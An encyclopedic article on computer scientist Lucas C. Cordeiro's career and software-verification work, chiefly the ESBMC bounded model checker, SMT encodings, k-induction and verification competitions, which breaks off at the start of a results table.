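# Lucas C. Cordeiro: career and work in software verification

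## Education and posts, from Manaus to Manchester

Lucas C. Cordeiro is a Brazilian computer scientist and a full professor in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Manchester. He works on software verification, which means checking that a program does what it should. His best-known work is ESBMC, a program that checks other programs for errors. He began it as a doctoral student at the University of Southampton and has led its development since. On his personal web page, *Lucas Cordeiro*, he also lists automated testing, software security and program synthesis (having a computer write a program from a specification) among his subjects. Much of his work concerns embedded systems, the computers inside larger products such as phones, televisions and airbag controllers.

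Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system has a stated property, which can be as simple as never dividing by zero. A proof covers every input, whereas ordinary testing runs the program on only some inputs and can miss one that makes it fail.

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be made true. Cordeiro's lecture slides *Exploiting the SAT Revolution for Automated Software Verification and Synthesis* give a small example with two variables and four conditions: "a or b", "not a or b", "a or not b", and "not a or not b". Any three can be met together, but not all four. According to the slides, modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables.

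An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also reasons directly about integers, machine words, arrays and similar data. This suits programs, because computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. For example, adding two positive 32-bit machine words can overflow and give a negative result.

Bounded model checking (BMC) searches all executions up to a fixed length k for a violation of a property. If it finds one, it produces a counterexample, which is the violating execution with its concrete input values. An error may still lie beyond step k if the search finds nothing.

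ESBMC is an open-source bounded model checker that uses SMT solvers. Cordeiro wrote it for C, the usual language of embedded software. By 2023 it also accepted C++, Java, Kotlin, Python and Solidity (a language for blockchain contracts), according to a diagram in Cordeiro's *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*.

The main dates of his career are these:

| Date | Degree or post |
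|---|---|
| 2004 | Bachelor's thesis, Federal University of Amazonas (UFAM) |
| 2007 | Master's thesis, UFAM |
| Four or five years before the doctorate | Software engineer, Siemens / BenQ Mobile and CTPIM / NXP |
| April 2011 | Doctoral thesis, University of Southampton |
| 2009 (on one account) to 2016 | Adjunct professor, UFAM |
| 2016 to 30 April 2018 | Researcher, University of Oxford |
| Undated, before Manchester | Research engineer, Diffblue |
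| By 28 November 2018 | Senior Lecturer, University of Manchester |
| By 29 November 2023 | Reader, University of Manchester |
| By 29 January 2025 | Full professor, University of Manchester |

### Engineering degrees and industry

Cordeiro studied at UFAM, in Manaus, the capital of the Brazilian state of Amazonas. His first degree was in electrical engineering, according to the career summary in his 2013 seminar *Model Checking Embedded Systems*. His earliest papers were in that field. In 2003 and 2004 he and several co-authors wrote about the earthing grids of the local power company, Manaus Energia, and mapped the electrical resistivity of the city's surface soil.

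His 2004 bachelor's thesis, *Developing Real-Time Applications with LEGO Mindstorms*, turned to programming. LEGO Mindstorms is a construction kit with a small programmable computer, motors and sensors, so a robot built from it is in effect a cheap embedded system. A real-time application must react within a set time.

For his 2007 master's thesis, Cordeiro proposed TXM, an agile method for developing the hardware and software of embedded systems together. In agile development, a team builds the product in short cycles and revises its plans as it goes, instead of fixing the whole design at the start. Agile methods developed around desktop and business software, and they are harder to apply to embedded products because the hardware limits memory, timing and power. In the same year, Cordeiro and colleagues published an article on using TXM to build medical devices, and in 2008 he, R. S. Barreto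 and M. Oliveira published a paper on a "semiformal" development methodology for embedded systems. The first publication of his doctorate, in 2009, was on semiformal verification of software in medical devices. Judging by these publications, it was a fairly short step from managing the development of embedded software to proving things about it.

Cordeiro's two later slide sets list a second master's degree, an undated "MSc in Embedded Systems", separately from his UFAM degrees. The 2023 set puts it before his first job in industry. The 2013 summary lists only one master's, and his web page lists three theses, two from UFAM and one from Southampton. Only his slides mention the second master's, which may have been a taught degree with no thesis that he thought worth listing.

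He also worked in industry before his doctorate. According to a biography on the website of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), he developed mobile phones at Siemens / BenQ and set-top boxes at CTPIM / NXP. BenQ, a Taiwanese electronics company, took over Siemens's phone business in 2005. NXP makes semiconductors, and CTPIM is a technology centre for the industrial district of Manaus. A set-top box decodes a broadcast or internet signal for a television.

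Cordeiro's slides list three jobs from these years, as configuration and build manager, feature leader, and set-top box software engineer. The set-top box job was at CTPIM / NXP, so the other two were presumably at the phone company. A feature leader is usually responsible for one function of the product from design to delivery. A configuration and build manager keeps track of the versions of a program's many parts and assembles them into a working whole. In 2005 Cordeiro published a paper with D. A. Louzado about configuration management for projects spread over several places. A 2007 paper with C. O. Becker and Barreto dealt with the use of Scrum, a popular agile method, in teams at more than one site.

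His biographies differ on how long all this lasted. The ICSE biography and *Lucas C. Cordeiro*, a profile on the site of FSE, another software-engineering conference, give four years. The University of Manchester profile and his own page, which are newer, give five. None of them gives a starting or finishing month, so the difference could be due to rounding. His bachelor's thesis dates from 2004 and his first Southampton paper from 2009, which leaves hardly any room for more than five years, and he must have done part of the work while writing his master's thesis.

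### From set-top boxes to verification

Cordeiro's doctoral thesis offers good circumstantial evidence that the phones and set-top boxes led him to verification. The abstract of *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Multi-threaded Software in Embedded Systems* (Cordeiro, 2011) begins with mobile phones and high-end television sets as examples of products that depend on correct embedded software. In the introduction, he writes that consumer-electronics companies race to be first to market and may skip development steps and lose quality as a result. He adds that they are moving more and more functions from hardware into software, which makes the finished design harder to check.

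He argued that the usual ways of catching defects took a lot of time and still missed many. Reviews by experienced engineers catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%, and together with testing they can take up to 70% of development time. These figures come from earlier studies he cites, so they show how he saw the problem but are little evidence about the companies he had worked for. But one of the case studies in the thesis is software for a set-top box, and another is a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. In the 2013 seminar, Cordeiro also listed "STB225" alongside ESBMC among the tools he had developed, and named NXP, his old employer, among the companies that had confirmed errors ESBMC found in their benchmark programs. He does not say outright in the thesis's introduction that his jobs gave him the idea, but his choice of examples makes it likely.

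Cordeiro wrote the thesis in Southampton's Department of Electronics and Computer Science under Bernd Fischer, with advice from Joao Marques-Silva and Michael Butler. Mark Zwolinski and Rupak Majumdar examined it. The department and ORSAS, a British scheme for overseas research students, funded him. The thesis, dated April 2011, presents a way of checking C programs with SMT solvers, including programs that run several threads.

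### The post at UFAM

He then worked as a lecturer in Manaus. According to ICSE, he was an adjunct professor in UFAM's Electronics and Computing Engineering Department from 2009 to 2016. In a Brazilian federal university, that title means a regular member of the faculty, unlike the American "adjunct", who usually teaches by the course. The start date is puzzling because he was still a doctoral student in England in 2009.

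The dates can both be right if UFAM appointed him during his doctorate and let him finish it abroad. He later had a similar arrangement. According to the same biography, he was on unpaid leave from UFAM while he worked at Oxford. The rank is a little odd for 2009, because Brazilian universities normally reserve it for people with doctorates, so he may have started on a lower one. The numbering on his 2023 career slide seems to put the lectureship after the doctorate. The first master's student he lists as his own at UFAM finished in 2013. On this evidence, 2009 is a plausible year for his appointment, and he began supervising regularly after his return.

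By 2013 he was acting course leader for electrical engineering and led a team of one doctoral, four master's and two bachelor's students. He continued to extend ESBMC there, including to C++ programs, and began working on the software of digital filters and controllers.

### Oxford and Diffblue

Cordeiro moved to the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science in 2016 as a researcher in the verification of embedded systems. His Oxford page gives his leaving date as 30 April 2018.

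Much of his work at Oxford was on digital controllers, which are programs that read sensors and adjust a machine to keep it stable. A machine is stable if a limited disturbance produces only a limited response. Engineers usually design a controller with exact arithmetic, but the processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has to round, which can ruin the design. Cordeiro's slides include a system that is stable when each number has 2 bits for the whole part and 13 for the fraction, but unstable when it has 13 and 2. He and his co-authors had presented DSVerifier, the tool that found this, in 2015, while he was at UFAM.

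At Oxford he worked with Alessandro Abate, Daniel Kroening and others on having a computer write the controller itself. One part of their method generates a controller, and the other searches for a case in which it fails to meet the specification, taking rounding into account. The first part uses any such counterexample to generate a better controller, and the process repeats until the second part finds no more failures. The group published the method at two conferences in 2017 and a longer version in the journal *Acta Informatica* in 2019.

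Cordeiro lists a job as research engineer at Diffblue, a company that makes automatic testing tools for Java, but gives no dates for it. One of his career slides apparently gives the Oxford post and the Diffblue job the same number, which suggests that he held them at about the same time. In 2018 he, Kroening and three co-authors published JBMC, a bounded model checker for Java programs. JBMC is close to Diffblue's line of business, but he does not say on his web page whether he built it there.

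### Manchester

He left Oxford at the end of April 2018 and was a Senior Lecturer at the University of Manchester by 28 November, when he gave a talk on verifying drone software in its *Digital Trust and Security Guest Lecture Series* (2018). His exact starting date at Manchester is uncertain, but it fell between those two dates unless the posts overlapped.

Cordeiro was a Reader, traditionally the rank below professor at British universities, by 29 November 2023, when he gave the Lancaster University seminar *An Exploration of Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies* (2023), on ESBMC and ChatGPT. On 29 January 2025, as a full professor, he delivered the University of Manchester's *Inaugural Chair Lecture* (2025), titled "Building Trustworthy Software and AI Systems". An inaugural lecture normally follows the promotion by some months, so the chair very probably dates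 from 2024. By the time of the lecture, he had added neural networks to his subjects, which already included embedded software.

At Manchester he leads the Systems and Software Security (S3) research group and teaches courses on software security and on algorithms. Since June 2021 he has also directed the university's Arm Centre of Excellence, which is linked to the British chip designer Arm.

Cordeiro is probably also the department's Business Engagement and Innovation Director, although his University of Manchester profile doesn't mention the post. His own page, the notice for his inaugural lecture and the department's list of industrial contacts, University of Manchester's *Contacts*, all include it. The profile is probably out of date, since it gives his total as more than 150 papers, while his own page gives more than 170. He seems to share the work with a colleague, Duncan Hull, whom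 the contacts list describes as "a Director" of the same area.

He still belongs to two postgraduate programmes at UFAM in Manaus, electrical engineering and informatics, and a doctoral student he supervised there finished in 2025. He also sits on the technical advisory board of Axiomise, which specialises in the formal verification of chip designs, and is chief technology officer of VeriBee, a company that grew out of his research at Manchester.

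## The doctoral work: checking embedded C programs with SMT solvers

When Cordeiro started his doctorate, bounded model checkers for C already existed. The best known was CBMC, which Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda had presented in 2004. CBMC translates a program into a formula for a SAT solver, so it has to break every machine word into single bits. According to Cordeiro's 2023 lecture slides, adding two w-bit words takes w extra variables and 6w clauses (short conditions), so one 32-bit addition takes 32 extra variables and 192 clauses. Multiplication takes far more. CBMC also replaced an array of s elements with s separate variables, so long arrays made long formulas.

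The translation also turned a single number into 32 unrelated bits, so the solver could no longer use ordinary algebra to shorten the search. Cordeiro worked on this problem under Bernd Fischer and with João Marques-Silva, a SAT-solving specialist then at University College Dublin. They planned to keep words and arrays whole and give the formula to an SMT solver.

Alessandro Armando and colleagues had already published an SMT-based checker for C, SMT-CBMC, in 2006, but it did not handle bit operations or pointer arithmetic and did not check for overflow, all of which matter often in embedded software. Cordeiro lists the "first SMT-based BMC for ANSI-C" among his results in the slides for a 2010 talk, *SMT-based Bounded Model Checking for Multi-threaded Software in Embedded Systems*, which goes too far given SMT-CBMC. In *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009),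 Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva make the narrower and more defensible claim that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had accurately treated the C constructs common in embedded software with SMT-based checking.

### The method

The method has four steps:

1. Unroll the loops. The tool replaces each loop with k nested copies of "if the condition holds, run the body". The new program has no loops, and each statement runs at most once.
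2. Give each assignment a fresh variable. If a program sets x to a and then adds 1 to x, the tool writes x0 = a and x1 = x0 + 1. Where two branches meet again, it adds a variable that takes its value from whichever branch ran. Compiler writers call this static single assignment form.
3. Collect the resulting equations as constraints C, and everything that ought to hold as properties P. P includes the programmer's own assertions and automatic checks, for instance that no array index is out of range and no pointer is null.
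4. Ask an SMT solver whether "C and not P" can be true. If it can, the solver's values for the variables give a counterexample. Otherwise no execution within the bound violates P.

More formally, let I describe the initial states, T(s, s′) a single step from state s to state s′, and φ the property. The solver looks for some i ≤ k and states s₀ to sᵢ that satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ ¬φ(sᵢ).

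Arrays need two operations. The term store(a, i, v) is array a with the value v written at position i, and select(a, j) is the value at position j of a. Two rules define them: selecting position j from store(a, i, v) gives v if i = j, and otherwise the old value, select(a, j). The size of the array no longer affects the size of the formula, but these arrays have no bounds, so the tool has to add checks that every index is within range.

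Cordeiro's lecture example has a two-element array a and two integers, i and x, whose starting values are unknown. If x is 0, the program sets a[i] to 0. Otherwise it sets a[i+2] to 1. It then asserts that a[i+1] equals 1. Slightly simplified, the formulas are:

```
C:  g  = (x = 0)
    a1 = store(a0, i, 0)
    a2 = store(a0, i + 2, 1)
    a3 = if g then a1 else a2

P:  0 ≤ i < 2
    0 ≤ i + 2 < 2
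    0 ≤ i + 1 < 2
    select(a3, i + 1) = 1
```

a0 is the unknown initial content of the array. If x = 1 and i = 0, then g is false, a2 is a0 with a 1 written at position 2, and a3 equals a2, so every line of C holds. But the second line of P becomes 0 ≤ 2 < 2, which is false, so "C and not P" is true and the solver has found an error. The program writes to a[2], although the array has only a[0] and a[1]. In C, such a write can silently overwrite other data. The assertion can also fail, because it reads a[1], which the program never set.

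As written, P tests the index i + 2 even when x is 0 and the program takes the other branch. The real tool attaches the branch condition to each check ("if x is not 0, then 0 ≤ i + 2 < 2"). The counterexample violates P with or without this condition.

Cordeiro and his colleagues reused CBMC's front end unchanged. It reads the C code and produces C and P, and they wrote a new back end that translates these for each SMT solver. They called the 2009 tool ESW-CBMC. *Context-Bounded Model Checking with ESBMC 1.17* (Cordeiro, Morse and colleagues, 2012) still described ESBMC as "derived from CBMC". The team has since replaced or extended virtually every component ESBMC shared with CBMC, according to *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a history of the tool co-written by its lead developer.

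### Speed against accuracy

An SMT solver can treat a C integer either as a machine word of fixed length or as a mathematical integer of any size. Machine words give exact results, including overflow. But Cordeiro and colleagues found that their solvers handled most checks faster with mathematical integers, so they let users choose between the two.

In 2012 Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva published a longer journal paper under the same title. By then the tool had become ESBMC and made this choice itself. It used mathematical integers by default and switched to machine words for variables involved in bit operations or in conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. Fractions were still a weakness, because ESBMC replaced floating-point values with numbers that had a fixed count of binary digits after the point. With four such digits, for example, 0.7 becomes either 0.6875 or 0.75, and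 a rounding error of that kind can make a program take the wrong branch.

The 2012 version also simplified the formula before calling the solver. In one short program for framing data packets, it cut the number of checks from 63 to 9, while CBMC cut them from 136 to 48. On 174 programs totaling about 70,000 lines of code, ESBMC took 439 seconds with every simplification on. Without the one that tracks constants written to arrays and records, it took 1,059 seconds and ran out of time on four programs. One simplification proved unnecessary because the solvers did the same job better.

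### Tests against other checkers

For the 2009 paper, Cordeiro and colleagues first compared three SMT solvers, CVC3, Boolector and Z3, on 15 C programs. They allowed one hour for each property on a machine with 4 GB of memory. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Program | Bound | CVC3 | Boolector | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 140 | out of memory | 183 | 163 |
| Insertion sort | 140 | out of memory | out of time | 143 |
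| MinMax | 1,000 | out of memory | 948 | 6 |
| Sum of an array | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Multiplication by bit operations | 8 | 272 | 8 | 28 |

Z3 was the only solver to finish every run, and they continued with it. In the 2012 paper, however, a newer version of CVC3 was the fastest of the three on the bitwise multiplication, at 3 seconds, although it still failed on other programs. The differences between Z3 and Boolector had become mostly small.

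Cordeiro's tool was next compared with SMT-CBMC on SMT-CBMC's own benchmark programs. With Z3, Cordeiro's tool was 20 to 40 times as fast according to the 2009 paper's summary, and up to 80 times as fast according to its table. On some programs, much of the gain came from Z3, since SMT-CBMC used a different solver, CVC3. When both tools used CVC3, Cordeiro's took 17 seconds and SMT-CBMC took 18 on Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest network connecting a set of points. But Cordeiro's tool was still about 90 times as fast on a program that sums an array, so its encoding clearly helped too.

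The more important comparison was with CBMC. Cordeiro and colleagues ran CBMC 2.9 and their own tool on 22 embedded programs, including five from an NXP set-top box. CBMC ran out of memory on two programs and out of time on three. The new tool finished all 22, though it needed 39 minutes for one, a Fourier transform. CBMC was more than twice as fast on one of the set-top box programs (591 seconds against 1,430). Both tools found the same three previously unknown errors.

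The 2012 comparison consisted of 33 runs on 32 programs, one of which was checked in two ways. CBMC 3.8 failed to finish 15 runs and ESBMC only two. But nine of CBMC's failures were internal errors, which show that CBMC 3.8 had bugs but are weak evidence about SAT solving. The other six, five time-outs and one case of running out of memory, are better evidence for the SMT approach. On the programs that both tools finished, Cordeiro and colleagues called ESBMC only "slightly faster". They left out CBMC's own recently added SMT back end because it was still unstable and failed on a large share of the programs.

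Cordeiro's 2010 slides describe SMT-based checking as more efficient than SAT-based checking, "but not uniformly". In 2023 he made a similar point, telling students that SMT solvers can be slower and that splitting an array into separate variables works surprisingly well below about 1,000 elements.

The best evidence that ESBMC was useful comes from its error reports, because outsiders checked some of them. In the 2012 paper, ESBMC found all the errors that other researchers had planted in NECLA and VERISEC, two collections of small programs. It also found 18 violations in 11 of the supposedly correct versions, and the collections' creators confirmed all 18. One came from using x % 32 as an array index. In C, this remainder can be negative when x is negative, so the index can fall before the start of the array. Across six collections with 250 programs, the paper lists one false alarm, an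 overflow warning about subtracting a start time from a later stop time.

### Programs with several threads

A multi-threaded program has several strands of execution, called threads, that share memory. The operating system can switch between threads at almost any moment, so their steps can run in many different orders, called interleavings. Some errors appear only in particular interleavings. Two threads have 20 possible interleavings if each has three steps, and 184,756 if each has ten.

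Limiting the switches between threads sharply reduces the number of interleavings. With at most two switches, the two three-step threads have only 6. Two of these have a single switch, with one thread running to its end before the other starts. In the other four, one thread pauses after its first or second step while the other runs from start to finish. For the ten-step threads, the number drops from 184,756 to 20. Researchers had used this limit before, reasoning that most real concurrency errors need only a few switches. Cordeiro and Fischer combined it with SMT solving, first in a technical report, *Bounded Model Checking of Multi-threaded Software using SMT solvers* (2010), and then in a paper at ICSE 2011.

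Cordeiro and Fischer (2011), in *Verifying Multi-threaded Software using SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checking*, tried three strategies:

- The lazy strategy builds one interleaving at a time, calls the solver on it, and stops at the first error. Each formula is small, but a correct program forces the tool to go through every interleaving within the limit.
- Schedule recording puts all the interleavings into one formula. Extra variables record which thread runs after each switch, and the solver picks their values. This needs only one call, but the formula can become enormous.
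- Underapproximation and widening, which they adapted from Orna Grumberg and colleagues, starts with the same formula but permits a single interleaving. If the solver proves that this one has no error, the tool inspects the proof. If the proof relied on the restrictions, the tool lifts those it used and tries again. If it did not, the result holds for all interleavings within the limit.

Their talk included an example with two threads. A writer sets val1 to 1, releases a lock, takes a second lock and sets val2 to val1 + 1. A reader copies both values and asserts that the second is one more than the first. In the first interleaving the lazy strategy tries, the writer finishes before the reader gets to val2, and the assertion holds. In the second, the reader runs between the writer's two updates, which is possible because each access is locked separately. It copies val1 = 1 and val2 = 0, and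 the assertion fails.

In the slides for the talk, Cordeiro and Fischer give results for 12 programs. Only the lazy strategy handled all of them, while each of the others ran out of memory on four. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Program | Interleavings | Lazy | Schedule recording | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system with an array error | 729 | under 1 | 360 | 786 |
| Ten threads with a data race | 154,574 | under 1 | out of memory | out of memory |
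| Data compressor, correct | 1,294 | 1,800 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Hash table, correct | 17,160 | 595 | 220 | 218 |
| Set-top box thumbnails, with errors | 3 | 95 | 14 | 12 |

The lazy strategy often reaches an error early, even though it looks naive. With the data race, only one of the 154,574 interleavings failed, and the tool found it in under a second.

Cordeiro and Fischer also compared ESBMC with CHESS, a Microsoft tool that runs a test repeatedly under different thread orders. On one faulty program with four threads, CHESS took 98 seconds and ESBMC less than one. With five threads, CHESS reached its one-hour limit, while ESBMC still took less than a second. But ESBMC's lazy strategy ran out of memory on two tests when they raised the number of thread switches to 18 and 13.

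A switch limit misses any error that needs more switches than the limit allows. In the CHESS comparison, Cordeiro and Fischer mostly set the limit to the smallest number that exposed the error, which ranged from four to eight. With a limit of three, ESBMC would have missed the errors in those programs. A user who doesn't know where the error is can't set the limit this way.

ESBMC could miss some errors however high the limit was set, because it did not consider switches between threads in the middle of a statement. A processor may carry out x = x + 1 as a read followed by a write, so two threads can both read 0 and both write 1, losing one of the additions. The paper acknowledges that ignoring such switches can hide behaviour, but reports no problems from this in its test programs. The thesis has separate checks for data races and for updates that another thread can interrupt. The method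 also assumes that all threads see each write to memory at once, which real multi-core processors do not always guarantee.

Cordeiro also used an additional thread to monitor the pulse oximeter program for violations of rules about the order of events. The last part of his thesis deals with software that keeps changing. His method uses the changes since the last check and the existing test cases to guide the new check, which avoids verifying everything again after each revision. He tried this on the set-top box software.

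### Beyond the bound: k-induction

The main objection to this method is that a bounded check proves nothing about executions longer than k. The tool can partly address this by adding an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop has ended, after the last copy of a loop body. If the assertion holds for every input, no execution is longer than k, and the result is a real proof.

For ten of the 32 programs in the 2012 comparison with CBMC, the bound was too small to cover every loop, and the computer did not have enough memory for a larger one. One of the ten was flex, a program of 14,192 lines, which ESBMC could check with a bound of only 2. Cordeiro and colleagues argued that embedded software is less affected by this problem because its programmers avoid recursion and dynamic memory, but it still affected three embedded programs, two of them from the NXP set-top box.

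Cordeiro later added k-induction to ESBMC with Fischer, Jeremy Morse, Denis Nicole and Mikhail Gadelha. The rule itself was older, and his thesis had already discussed it as background. For a given k it has three parts:

- The base case looks for a violation within k passes through the loop. This is ordinary bounded model checking.
- The forward condition asks whether every execution leaves the loop within k passes. If so, and the base case found no violation, the program is correct.
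- The inductive step starts the loop from arbitrary values. It asks whether the property, if it has held for k passes, must also hold after the next one.

If the base case finds a violation, the tool reports it. If either of the other two parts succeeds, the tool reports a proof. Otherwise, it increases k and tries again. If it reaches the maximum k without a result, it reports "unknown".

Cordeiro illustrates this with a loop that subtracts 1 from x as long as x is greater than 0. The starting value is unknown, x is unsigned (it cannot be negative), and the property is that x equals 0 after the loop. With k = 1, the base case covers starting values 0 and 1, and both end at 0. The forward condition fails because a start at 2 needs a second pass. With 32-bit words it would keep failing until k reached 4,294,967,295, which is impractical. The inductive step starts with any positive x and assumes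 the loop has ended. Then x is not greater than 0, and since it cannot be negative, it must be 0. This proves the property for every starting value.

Most loops are harder to prove this way, because the arbitrary values in the inductive step include some that no real execution can reach. Suppose the same program also saves the starting value of x in n and counts the passes in y, which starts at 0. At the end y should equal n, and in every real execution it does. But the inductive step may start with x = 1, y = 7 and n = 3. After one pass the loop ends with y = 8, and the property fails. A larger k does not help, because the step can start with a larger x.

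Adding the loop invariant x + y = n as an assumption rules out the impossible starting state. The invariant holds before the loop, and each pass preserves it by subtracting 1 from x and adding 1 to y. When the loop ends, x is 0, so y must equal n, and the proof succeeds.

A person or a tool has to find the invariant. ESBMC can automatically work out a range for each variable, for example that a is at most 100 on one branch, and according to Cordeiro this lets k-induction prove more programs correct. But these ranges cannot express a relation between variables, such as x + y = n. More recently, Cordeiro and others have used LLMs to suggest invariants.

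## Research groups, collaborators, funding and awards

Cordeiro set up his first research group, the Systems and Software Verification Laboratory (SSVLab), at UFAM in Manaus. According to Dantas and colleagues, the lab still maintains ESBMC's public code repository. For these years, Cordeiro lists grants from the Nokia Institute of Technology, Samsung, the state of Amazonas and Brazil's national research council. A Royal Society exchange grant also supported joint work with Fischer in Southampton from 2011 to 2013.

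### Manaus and Oxford

Three colleagues recur as co-authors in Cordeiro's UFAM publications. Raimundo Barreto had written with him since 2007, before Cordeiro's doctorate. The two built Map2Check with H. O. Rocha, whose doctorate Cordeiro co-supervised. Map2Check generates tests for memory errors in C programs, and they entered it in SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. Eddie de Lima Filho worked with Cordeiro on a wider range of programs, including digital filters, interactive television applications and software for graphics processors. Iury Bessa worked with him on digital controllers.

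The work on controllers led to DSVerifier, which H. I. Ismail, one of Cordeiro's master's students, presented in 2015 with Bessa, Cordeiro, J. E. Chaves Filho and Lima Filho. An engineer enters a controller design and the number of bits the processor will use, and the tool searches for overflows, missed deadlines, instability and limit cycles. A limit cycle is an oscillation that rounding can keep going forever, so a drone might never stop rocking. The group later applied DSVerifier to software that controls the attitude (tilt and heading) of drones.

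This work continued at Oxford. In 2016 and 2017 Cordeiro and Daniel Kroening had a British grant for DSVerifier, and Bessa co-wrote the Oxford papers on generating controllers automatically. Cordeiro and Kroening also wrote the Java checker JBMC with Pascal Kesseli, Peter Schrammel and Marek Trtik. JBMC reads bytecode, the instructions a compiler produces from Java code, so it can check a program without its source code. Schrammel, of the University of Sussex and Diffblue, represented JBMC at SV-COMP in 2024, so Cordeiro does not seem to lead it the way he leads ESBMC.

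Mikhail Gadelha's career shows how the groups connect. In 2013 he finished a master's at UFAM under Cordeiro, on checking C++ programs by k-induction. He then went to Southampton, where Cordeiro had studied, and completed a doctorate on k-induction and floating-point numbers in 2019, according to the ESBMC project's publication list. He was also first author of the 2018 paper on ESBMC 5.0, with Cordeiro, Fischer, Denis Nicole, Jeremy Morse and Felipe Monteiro as co-authors. Morse had also written a Southampton thesis on model checking, and Monteiro was another of Cordeiro's master's students in Manaus.

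### Manchester

Cordeiro lists seven doctoral students who have completed their degrees, four at Manchester and three at UFAM in Brazil. He co-supervised two of them. He also lists 35 master's students, 17 at Manchester and 18 at UFAM. Three of the Manchester doctorates dealt with finding errors in ordinary software. Fatimah Aljaafari worked on programs with several threads, Mohannad Aldughaim on calculating the ranges of variables, and Kaled Alshmrany on test generation. The fourth, by X. Song, was about neural networks.

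Several master's projects contributed to ESBMC. Kunjian Song wrote a 2021 thesis on checking Solidity contracts, was first author of the 2022 paper on ESBMC's Solidity version, and then led the work on a new C++ version. T. Wu wrote a master's thesis on Java programs and then worked on the study of Arm firmware described below.

Arm and the University of Manchester fund the Arm Centre of Excellence, which Dantas and colleagues describe as applying formal methods to processors, firmware and system software. Arm gets access to ESBMC, a say in research priorities and a supply of trained researchers, while the university gets money and unpublished Arm test programs. Cordeiro lists himself as principal investigator on an Arm grant for the centre that ran from 2017 to 2021. He joined the university only in 2018, so he presumably took the grant over from someone else.

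### New languages for ESBMC

ESBMC began with C and supported older C++ by 2012. In 2014 the team added CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Solidity, Kotlin and CHERI C followed in 2022, modern C++ in 2023, and Python and Rust in 2024. CHERI is a processor design in which each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may use, and the hardware enforces them. Dantas and colleagues count nine languages, but they include C++ twice, once for each version of its translator.

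ESBMC has a separate translator for each language, which converts programs into a common internal form. The rest of the tool, including k-induction and the connection to the solvers, works on that form, so a university group could add many languages in a few years. Some translators are more mature than others. Dantas and colleagues still list full Java support as future work, although ESBMC can read some Java through its Kotlin translator.

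Python was particularly challenging because a variable's type can change while the program runs, whereas each variable in an SMT formula must have a fixed type, such as number or string. ESBMC relies on type annotations in the code and infers the remaining types.

### Errors in Ethereum and Arm software

In 2023 and 2024 the Ethereum Foundation funded Cordeiro and Youcheng Sun to check Ethereum's consensus specification, the rules by which thousands of computers agree on the blockchain's transaction history. The specification is written as executable Python code, and Cordeiro and Sun built ESBMC's Python version with B. Farias, Rafael Menezes and Lima Filho.

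According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC found that the function integer_squareroot could divide by zero. Nobody had reported the error before, and the specification's maintainers confirmed and corrected it. The integer square root of n is the largest whole number whose square is no more than n, so for 15 it is 3. A common method starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and n/x, which fails if x becomes 0. An overflow can cause this. For example, adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number gives 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. A random test has about one chance in 18 quintillion of trying that number, but a solver covers every input.

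Dantas and colleagues stress that the network secured more than $115 billion at the time, and that the foundation offers up to $1 million for reports of errors in this part of the system. These figures show why the code matters, but they don't measure how much damage this error could have done. Separate teams follow the specification to write the software that runs the network, and they may or may not copy a given error.

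The Arm study concerned the Realm Management Monitor, firmware in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. This architecture lets a program run in a protected area, called a realm, that even the operating system cannot read. The monitor manages the realms, so an error in it could expose the data they protect. Wu, S. Xiong, Edoardo Manino, G. Stockwell and Cordeiro checked parts of it with ESBMC and published the results in 2024. Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC found 23 property violations that CBMC had missed, including a critical error in converting a pointer to an integer, which they describe as confirmed.

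The Arm result is strong evidence that ESBMC can find property violations in real firmware that its closest rival, CBMC, does not. But ESBMC's own developers ran the comparison, and a property violation is not necessarily a security vulnerability, since it may require conditions that never arise in use. Dantas and colleagues also acknowledge that CBMC is still the standard tool of its kind in industry and far more widely used.

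### Paper prizes

Cordeiro's three main paper prizes come from ICSE and from the conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE):

| Prize | Paper | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| ICSE 2011, Distinguished Paper | "Verifying Multi-threaded Software using SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checking" | Cordeiro, Fischer |
| ASE 2023, Most Influential Paper | Almost certainly "SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software" (2009) | Cordeiro, Fischer, Marques-Silva |
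| ASE 2024, Distinguished Paper | "LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling" | Pirzada, Bhayat, Cordeiro, Reger |

Cordeiro marks the ICSE winner in his publication list, but for the 2023 prize he names only the award and not the paper. The winner was probably the 2009 paper, because prizes for influence go to papers that have been out for many years and this is the only one he published at ASE before 2017. The University of Manchester records an October 2024 prize for three of the LLM paper's four authors. That paper probably won it, since it is his only one at ASE 2024.

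He has also shared smaller prizes, including a best-paper award at a 2008 Association for Computing Machinery conference for work on real-time software and another at a 2015 Brazilian conference for a paper on k-induction.

### Competition results

SV-COMP tests each verifier on thousands of programs for which the organisers know the right answers. A verifier earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program has the required property and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting that a faulty program has the property. An answer of "unknown" scores 0. The verifier must also supply a witness, evidence for its answer that another program can check.

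The penalty for passing one faulty program cancels out 16 correct proofs. Infer, a widely used bug finder, scored −131,447 in one category in 2026. The organisers also adjust the scores so that a sub-category with thousands of programs does not decide the whole category.

Test-Comp compares tools that generate tests for programs. In one category, a tool scores when its tests trigger a known error, and in the other, its score depends on the share of the program's branches that its tests run. The main entry from Cordeiro's group is FuSeBMC, which Alshmrany developed and which uses ESBMC as a component.

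| Year | ESBMC at SV-COMP | FuSeBMC at Test-Comp |
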